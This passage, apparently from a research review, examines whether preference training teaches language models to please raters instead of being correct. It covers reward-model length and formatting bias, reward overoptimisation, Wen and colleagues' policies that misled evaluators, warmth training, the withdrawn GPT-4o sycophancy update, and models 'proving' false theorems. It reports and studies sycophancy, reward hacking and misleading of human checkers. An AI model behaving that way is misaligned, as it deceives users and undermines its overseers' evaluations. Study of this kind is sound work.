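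The same study contains evidence that comparisons do not always teach reward models to value polish. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 label the texts for 19 features and estimated how much each feature added to the reward. Training on HH-RLHF reduced the effect of eloquence from 1.40 points to 0.81 and changed the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09. Scores ranged over about 14 or 15 points in both versions of the model, so a change of scale does not explain these shifts. The comparisons seem to have made the reward model less dependent on eloquence, though the dataset concerns helpfulness and harm more than technical accuracy.

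### People and AI raters compared

AI judges agree with people fairly well on average. The other part of Preference Proxy Evaluations contains 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. The best single AI judges matched the vote about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties. Some of the mismatch must come from differences among the voters, because no judge can predict every vote if two users would choose different answers from the same pair.

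AI judges exaggerate some human preferences. Agreeable answers won 59 per cent of unequal pairs in two of the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, while AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose sycophantic answers 75 to 85 per cent of the time. The two studies used different pairs, so the size of the exaggeration is uncertain. People and AI judges often disagreed about padded and vague answers.

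A more recent example concerns taste in fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering. The students chose that story 55 per cent of the time and agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. A panel of AI judges favoured the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs.

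Twenty of the pairs compared a story by DeepSeek-R1 with one by DeepSeek-V3. The readers leaned towards V3, but the judges favoured R1 in 19 of these pairs. The judges tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences. All five versions of the judging system leaned the same way, so adding more versions would not have revealed the problem. The panel had also agreed reasonably well with human ratings on the older stories that the researchers used to select it.

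AI raters have an advantage where they know the subject better than human raters do. A contractor with a few minutes and no mathematical training probably couldn't match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 86 per cent in competition maths. Automated checkers have also found mistakes that experts missed, as OSVerify did in OpenAI's preprints. But OSVerify was checking proofs for errors, while an AI judge may have to choose the better of two answers on general merit. A fair comparison would give people and AI judges the same answers with known errors, the same tools and the same instructions.

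A reward model can also disagree with a human label because the label is wrong. When Revel and colleagues' reward model disagreed with the human label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 agreed with the label only 34 per cent of the time. When the reward model agreed with the label both times, GPT-4 did so 86 per cent of the time. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy comparisons. GPT-4's choices do not prove that the labels were wrong, because two AI systems can make the same mistake.

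### From a biased score to a trained model

Frick and colleagues tested whether scores on reward model benchmarks predict how language models perform after training. They used nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers from 128,000 candidates, then used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each one's choices. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in comparisons among these models and three unmodified ones.

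The reward models' accuracy on the 16,038 human comparisons predicted the resulting Chatbot Arena ratings better than their ability to pick verifiably correct answers did. The best correlation was about 0.8. This is unsurprising, since both the comparisons and the ratings came from Chatbot Arena votes. The human comparisons are therefore the better benchmark for making a popular model, but that model may not be the most correct one. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the human comparisons became slightly worse predictors, while the correctness tests predicted as well as before.

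Copies trained with four of the nine reward models were rated no higher than the original. One of the four was the Skywork model that led RM-Bench, whose copy scored 1,176 against the original's 1,178. The copy trained with InternLM2-7B reached 1,204, even though that reward model scored the correct program higher only 44 per cent of the time. A reward model's benchmark score can therefore be a poor guide to how well a policy trained with it performs, at least with one small starting model and one training method.

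RM-Bench provides some evidence that a reward model's bias carries over to the policy trained with it. Liu and colleagues examined policies trained with four reward models. Policies whose reward models were less influenced by style on general questions lost less of their score when an evaluation adjusted for length and formatting. On maths, code and safety tasks, the correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance was 0.55, but with so few models this could be due to chance.

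*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy is too crude a measure of a reward model because it treats every departure from the true reward as harmful, even though errors vary in how they affect training. For example, a bonus for lists cannot change a policy that already puts every answer in a list.

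## Training experiments: what changes in the model and what does not

A biased reward model matters only if training passes the bias on to the policy. Researchers can test this by training a policy against a known reward and comparing its answers before and after. Most of these experiments measured length, layout or a simulated preference, and only a few checked whether the answers were correct. The best-known experiments are from 2022 to 2024 and used policies with 7 billion parameters or fewer, which are small and dated by 2026 standards.

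### Rewarding length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained versions of Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). They used three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, under instructions that made one worse.

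Answers grew longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Answers in the same band are similar in length, so length explains little of any gain there.

They also replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length, and repeated the training. This reward is highest for an answer of exactly L tokens and does not depend on content.

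| Setting | Average tokens, before and after normal training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins against starting model, normal training | Wins against starting model, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Only about 2 per cent came from other changes, a rough estimate because few of the trained policy's answers were as short as the starting model's. When a larger β kept the lengths closer together, the share from other changes was still only 15 per cent. Stack answers were already near the maximum length, so the policy had less to gain by extending them.

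The win rates come from AI judges that imitate human annotators, and these judges may themselves favour length, but that cannot fully explain the formula's success. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers than training on the formula did (141 tokens against 118), yet those answers won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Training must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by adding description. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD.

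A developer who looked only at win rates could not have distinguished the learned reward from a formula that ignores content. This is a serious criticism of the reward models of 2023, but the experiment measured preference, not correctness, so it doesn't show that the longer answers were less correct. The WebGPT reward model also agreed with human choices only 61.5 per cent of the time, and a better one might have given the policy more than length to learn from.

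Optimisation pressure substantially affected answer length in only one of three settings. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but hardly changed the length of answers on Stack and RLCD.

### Planting a bias towards lists and bold text

Singhal and colleagues studied biases already in the data, but Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately added one in *From Lists to Emojis*, which makes cause and effect easier to establish. They removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a set of AI-labelled preferences, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except for that formatting, with the formatted answer marked as preferred. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 further pairs that differed only in format.

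| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full collection had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.70 per cent is at most about 500 pairs. This small number is enough because a reward model can learn only formatting from a pair with identical content.

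Ordinary data rarely contain such clean pairs, though the overall imbalance can be larger. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, 7.6 per cent of preferred answers contained bold text, against 4.5 per cent of rejected ones. Some of the answers with bold text may also have been better, so their high scores from the reward model might not be due to the bold text alone.

AI judges can add biases that people do not have. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emojis in about 87 per cent of otherwise identical pairs, and the version with links equally often. People showed no such preference. A developer who uses an AI judge to label data may therefore train a policy into habits that human raters would not have rewarded.

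The researchers next used the biased reward models to train policies. In the offline version of DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and training used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The starting model already used bold text and lists often, and training with the biased rewards made both more common.

Zhang and colleagues say online training is riskier because the policy keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them. They argue that changing the format is easier than improving the content, so the policy changes the format first. If, for example, 40 per cent of a policy's answers contained lists and each round of training multiplied the odds of a list by 1.5, the share would reach 69 per cent after three rounds. This assumes the developer measures the KL penalty from the latest policy in each round. Measuring it from the original model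 would limit the total drift.

These experiments show that a small bias in preference data can pass through a reward model into an 8-billion-parameter policy. They measure the share of answers with a certain layout, so they do not show whether the content got better or worse.

### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

To see when training starts to do harm, researchers need to measure true quality repeatedly as the policy changes, and human ratings are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead ran a simulation in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, replaced the human raters. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a small reward model while recording the large model's score, which they call the gold reward.

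At first, the gold reward and the small reward model's score both rose. With more optimisation, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the term overoptimisation only for the phase after the peak, when a higher score from the small model means a lower true reward.

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Then the gold reward is

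- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β here has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Under the best-of-N formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at d = a/b. That is twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

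In practice, best-of-N degrades a model's answers slowly. If the gain peaked at 100 draws, the formula implies that losing all of it would take about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The toy model with independent qualities cannot produce such a fall, so the reward models in this simulation must have made more harmful kinds of error, for example larger errors on unusual answers that a policy produces only after moving far from its starting point.

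Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that it kept the policy from moving as far but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and related methods, even though they do not use a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

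Gao and colleagues measured how much worse a policy performs because its reward model imitates the rater poorly. Their gold reward was also a model of human preferences, and may have given higher scores to longer or more confident answers, as people do. If so, a policy's answers could become steadily wordier and more confident without lowering the gold reward. Detecting this would require human raters and an independent answer key.

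### Approval and accuracy measured together

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write programs. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the policy chose one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The answer key came from several readers who had no time limit.

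Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained policies with three rewards. Two came from reward models for the passages, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. The third, for programming, gave the policy a point if its program passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule matched the evaluators' judgements better than the full set of tests did.

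| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed after training in any of the three settings, but people approved of more answers. In the passage setting, when the reward came from verdicts on arguments, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

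Carelessness does not explain the result, since the evaluators used the full three minutes on passages from both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result was not produced by a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest because it depends on ten people.

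Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and accepted errors increased much less. Because the training method was the same, the comparison suggests that the larger increase under the other reward came from what that reward left out, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The programming reward is based on a couple of easy tests, like those a competent but hurried rater might run. After training, wrong programs more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote themselves, which the policy had never seen. This means the policy had become better at passing the kind of check that evaluators also relied on, beyond just memorising the two tests used in training.

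### Stories that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. During training on the passages, both reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true to the text.

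The policy also saw little of each passage, because the code cut it to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the remaining text contained too little information to answer the question. Before reinforcement learning, the policy already chose option B 88.5 per cent of the time. Afterwards, in Chandna and colleagues' runs of the original code, policies gave the same letter in about 98 per cent of their answers.

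The critics then corrected the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, which can process longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to focus on correctness. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50 per cent.

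When the researchers cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the difference in accuracy. But the policy and the reward model lost and regained the text together, so the comparison cannot show whether accuracy was low because the reward model couldn't check the answers or because the policy couldn't work them out.

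According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters often cannot read everything. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the omission and that judges in the earlier work it followed had other aids. The objection is fair. Raters who compare answers about a document can normally open it, so the passage results are poor evidence about ordinary preference training. They are better evidence about a scorer that cannot check at all, which is w = 0 in the toy model. A contractor rating answers to a frontier question may be close to that position, although the policy might have far more information about the subject than Wen and colleagues' policy had about its missing story.

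The human measurements are not in dispute. Evaluators had the passages and accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their work does not show whether the wrong answers that remained after the repaired training would also have been more convincing. A policy that is right 72 per cent of the time could still make errors that are harder to detect.

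The programming experiment is more reliable because the policy received the full problem description in roughly two thirds of cases and the reward depended on whether the program worked, though only on two easy tests. However, the code limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. The critics examined the experiment but did not retrain a policy on it. It remains the best evidence here that training on a partial check can raise approval without raising accuracy.

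Chandna and colleagues still think the underlying risk is plausible. They studied training on ratings from paid annotators, but they say training on feedback from users has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

### Changes that need no preferences

A model can also acquire a more pleasing style without preference training, because the imitation stage that usually comes first can pass on the layout, length and tone of the example answers. Wen and colleagues' policy already leaned heavily towards option B after imitation, before it had received any reward. Comparing the finished policy with the raw model it started from could not show which stage had produced such a habit.

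Imitation also makes human evaluation harder. Wen and colleagues cite *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) among the evidence that evaluators take shortcuts and miss subtle errors.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, isolated the effect of tone. They collected 3,667 message-reply pairs from real chatbot conversations and had a language model rewrite each reply to sound warmer while conveying the same content. They then trained five models (Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten replies, without using preference comparisons or a reward model.

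The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four, by 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points. The average increase was 7.4 points, smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. When the user added a false belief, as in "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points. It also widened when the user expressed sadness.

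The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), which presents a later version of the work, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject the myth, but a warm model might call coughing an interesting response and discuss how it could help.

Several checks support the view that the warm tone caused the extra errors. The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before training, and were consistently lower than the warm versions'. Warm answers were shorter than the originals, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but warmth still raised the error rate by 7.0 points after the researchers controlled for length. The warm models' scores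 on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed, apart from one drop in the smallest model, so they had mostly kept the ability to answer. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

If rewriting the replies to be warmer also softened their corrections, the models may have learned to soften corrections as well as to sound friendly. Either way, training a chatbot to imitate friendly replies could make it more sycophantic, and an outsider might easily attribute the change to preference training instead.

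Besides offering a rival explanation, these results suggest that warmth and correctness can conflict in current models, especially when a user is upset or mistaken. In the toy model, a negative correlation between appeal and correctness allows optimisation to lower correctness. If raters reward warmth, preference training might cause the same errors. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train on preferences, so they could not test this.

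### Whether correctness fell or failed to rise

The experiments that measured correctness give mixed results, and the largest improvement came from a reward model trained on human preferences.

| Experiment | Model trained | What training rewarded | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, passages | Llama-2-7B | Arguments, scored without the passage | Barely changed |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Passing two easy tests | Barely changed |
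| Wen and colleagues, comparison runs | The same two models | True correctness | Rose |
| Chandna and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Answers and arguments, scored with the passage | 49% → 72% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Five models, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Nothing; imitation of warm replies | Errors up 7.4 points |

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) also report a null result in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model that led RewardBench 2. Over four runs, ordinary RLHF changed neither the policy's accuracy on trivia questions nor the confidence it expressed. Accuracy dropped only when they added a length penalty.

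None of these preference-training runs with an ordinary learned reward clearly reduced correctness. Correctness did not rise in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but with 250 questions per task they could easily have missed a change of a few points in either direction. The only clear and general fall came after a model was trained to imitate a warm style. The training evidence therefore supports the modest reading of the thesis, that approval can grow faster than accuracy, much better than the stronger reading, that preference training makes a model wrong more often.

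The causal evidence is strongest for surface features. Planted comparisons changed how a reward model scored lists and bold text, and the biased rewards then changed the layout of an 8-billion-parameter policy's answers. A reward for length alone produced longer answers that AI judges preferred. The causal evidence on people's willingness to accept errors consists of Wen and colleagues' comparison between partial rewards and true correctness, in 7-billion-parameter models. In the part of that comparison that used passages, the effect of the rewards cannot be separated from the effect of the missing text.

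It is hard to say what would happen with much larger policies. The work on DPO found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length, which suggests that experiments at this scale show more padding than larger models would produce. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but reached its peak at almost the same distance and exploited the reward model no more. Neither result covers the danger that Wen and colleagues studied. A more capable policy will make fewer mistakes on a given set of questions, but the remaining ones may be those that a person with three minutes to check is least likely to notice.

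## Released models and public leaderboards

In a training experiment, researchers choose the reward and can observe its effects, but the models are usually small. Released models are much larger, and their developers publish little about their training. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days. The company then explained which rewards it had changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

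OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

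In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, on 2 May, was more specific. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory of the user. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

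Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. In the toy model with good checking, the reward is 0.4s + 0.8c, where s is appeal and c is correctness, and keeping the best of 16 answers raises correctness by 1.58 standard deviations. Suppose a thumbs signal adds 0.8 to the weight on appeal and leaves the weight on correctness unchanged. The same selection then raises correctness by only 0.98 standard deviations, while the gain in appeal rises from 0.79 to 1.47.

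OpenAI's staff could see the training, so their explanation is more credible than an outsider's guess, but it is still tentative. They call it an early assessment and say that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

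The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs ratings and choices between two answers, which measure the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. If people like being agreed with, a more sycophantic model scores better on both. The expert testers were a more independent check.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try an optional early-testing phase and announce small updates. In its first account, it had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and give users more control over the model's personality. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

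The episode is strong evidence that a model can become too agreeable while its developer's measures of user approval look good. It provides little evidence about technical correctness. OpenAI reports no rise in wrong answers to technical questions, and its offline tests, which include maths and coding, showed no general problem.

### Style and votes on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn users' votes between pairs of unnamed models into ratings. In August 2024, the organisers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang published *Does Style Matter?*, which added four style features to the formula:

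P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here θ is a model's strength, and each z measures how far answer A exceeds answer B in length, headings, bold text or lists. Fitting all the θs and γs together estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and layout.

Length had the largest weight, at about 0.25, against roughly 0.03 or less for each kind of formatting. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one standard deviation longer on the length measure should win about 56 per cent of the time. When the organisers applied the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena made the corrected ranking its default in 2025. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses an AI judge, has a similar correction for length.

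The correction for length and layout can go too far, because it also discounts answers that are longer for a good reason. It leaves in place any advantage that flattery gives an answer of ordinary length and layout. Voters may also not have checked the answers, and the correction does not address that.

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how far tuning for votes can raise a model's rank. Meta advertised a high Arena score for an experimental chat version of its Maverick model, which had reached second place. The downloadable version was different and later entered at around 32nd place. Arena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference, and they released more than 2,000 of that version's contests for inspection. Many of the experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Meta did not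 say exactly how the two versions differed, so the gap can't all be attributed to style.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the Llama 4 launch. Publishing only the best of many scores exaggerates a model's strength, even if the developer does no tuning. If 27 variants are equally good and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants also differ from one another, so a developer who tests many of them privately can learn which style of answer voters prefer.

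Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on Arena data. Its win rate on a test built from Arena-style prompts more than doubled, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve. This result would be expected if models learn more from the votes about pleasing voters than about facts, although a small amount of chat data is unlikely to add much general knowledge in any case. Arena's organisers replied that the paper contained factual errors, and that any developer could submit as many models as it wished for private testing.

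### How often models side with the user

Arena votes mix agreement with every other quality of an answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured one kind of agreement directly, namely approval of something the user has done or plans to do. Their paper appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models on three sets of prompts:

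- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the community had judged to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

The headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* makes this clear in its description of the chart, though its text repeats "49 percent". On the advice requests, human answers affirmed the user in 39 per cent of cases and the models averaged about 87 per cent, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49 per cent would have put the models at about 58 per cent, but no model scored below 77 per cent on these requests.

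That rate counts only answers that clearly approve or clearly disapprove. An AI judge sorted the answers, and the researchers left out the neutral ones and those that simply helped without comment, because human annotators could not reliably tell these two groups apart. The exclusions make up between 57 and 86 per cent of each model's answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the full counts in an earlier version of the paper, from which one can work out shares of all the answers:

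| Source of advice | Clearly approved | Clearly disapproved | Approval as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 91% |

Mistral-7B approved of users' actions about as often as people did, but it scores 77 per cent because it hardly ever disapproved. All 11 models disapproved in 7 per cent of cases or fewer, so much of the gap comes from a reluctance to criticise, and less of it comes from open praise than the headline suggests.

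The human answers are not a neutral standard either. Most were popular Reddit replies and some came from professional advice columnists, and readers of both may reward bluntness. Cheng and colleagues say their human baselines may reflect the norms of particular groups.

On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers present this as 51 points above a human rate of zero, but the human rate is zero because the set included only posts where the community blamed the poster. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would also have sided with the poster about half the time. The spread between models is more informative, since it ran from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen, and chance would not produce that over 2,000 posts.

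### Agreement and tone kept apart

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had blamed the person asking, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to regard the user's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

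The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Belief that one was right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

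Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the source of those replies more and were more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one.

The first experiment separated agreement from tone. Half of the replies were warm and casual, and half were neutral and machine-like, with the same content. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, their willingness to make amends, or how they rated the replies' quality. With about 200 people in each group, a small effect could have gone undetected, but agreement clearly mattered more than friendliness here.

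This does not contradict Ibrahim and colleagues' results on warm models. They studied how training for warmth changes a model's answers, while Cheng and colleagues kept the answer fixed and measured how readers reacted to it. Removing the friendly phrases but leaving the verdicts alone would probably not have reduced the effect on users.

The second experiment changed only the label on a reply. Telling people that the reply came from a human raised its rated quality by 0.64 points, close to the effect of agreement in the first experiment. The label did not change how much the reply influenced their judgement of the dispute, so people can think less of a source and still be swayed by it as much.

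These ratings fit OpenAI's account of its thumbs data, because people who received approval rated the replies higher. They do not show that people prefer falsehoods. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, and there was no neutral version for comparison because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. People may therefore have been marking down an unwelcome verdict as much as rewarding a pleasant one. For the live chats, the researchers also chose conflicts because reasonable people could take either side.

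Approval raised ratings least in the live chats, whereas Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts implies that it should have raised them most there. The experiments therefore don't support the conjecture, but they differ in too many other ways to refute it.

### Proofs of false theorems

Personal disputes rarely have a right answer, so these results don't measure technical correctness. A stricter test is possible in mathematics. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked ten models to prove false statements.

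The benchmark began with more than 600 problems from school competitions held in 2025, most of them too recent for the models to have seen in training. GPT-5 mini used the official or community solution to turn each problem into a false but plausible claim. For example, one original problem asks for a proof that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad refined the claims and discarded the weak ones, leaving 504. An answer counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and offered a "proof" anyway. An AI judge classified the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 95 per cent of a sample of 250.

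| Model | False statements "proved" | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 48.4% |

GPT-5's rate was 38.9 per cent on the 321 problems that call for a full proof. Together with the overall figure, this implies a rate of about 12 per cent on the other 183 problems, which originally asked for a number or formula. Tests that use only short-answer questions would therefore greatly understate the model's rate on proofs.

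It is debatable how much of this is sycophancy. A model that cannot solve a problem may fail to detect that the altered claim is false, in which case it has made a mistake rather than deferred to the user. GPT-5 "proved" 47.7 per cent of the false claims whose original problem it had failed to solve, and 21.5 per cent of those whose original it had solved. The second figure is the better measure of sycophancy, because the model had shown that it could handle the mathematics in those cases. That figure may still include some mistakes, because working out a true result is easier than spotting a false one presented as fact.

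Petrov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that all the models did substantially worse on the problems they could not solve. The rate for GPT-OSS-120B was 43.2 per cent on unsolved problems and 42.4 per cent on solved ones, and Grok 4's rates were less than five points apart.

Ability does not fully explain how often models "prove" false claims. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same share of the original problems, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" nearly twice as many false claims. Differences in training presumably account for the gap. Preference training might be the cause, since raters who cannot follow a proof may still like to receive one. But developers also train models on large sets of maths problems with verifiable rewards, and if every problem in those sets has a solution, a model may learn to assume that one exists. It would then produce the same bogus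 proofs even if no rater preferred them.

### Signs of change

Evidence on whether sycophancy has fallen is mixed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had dropped from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them.

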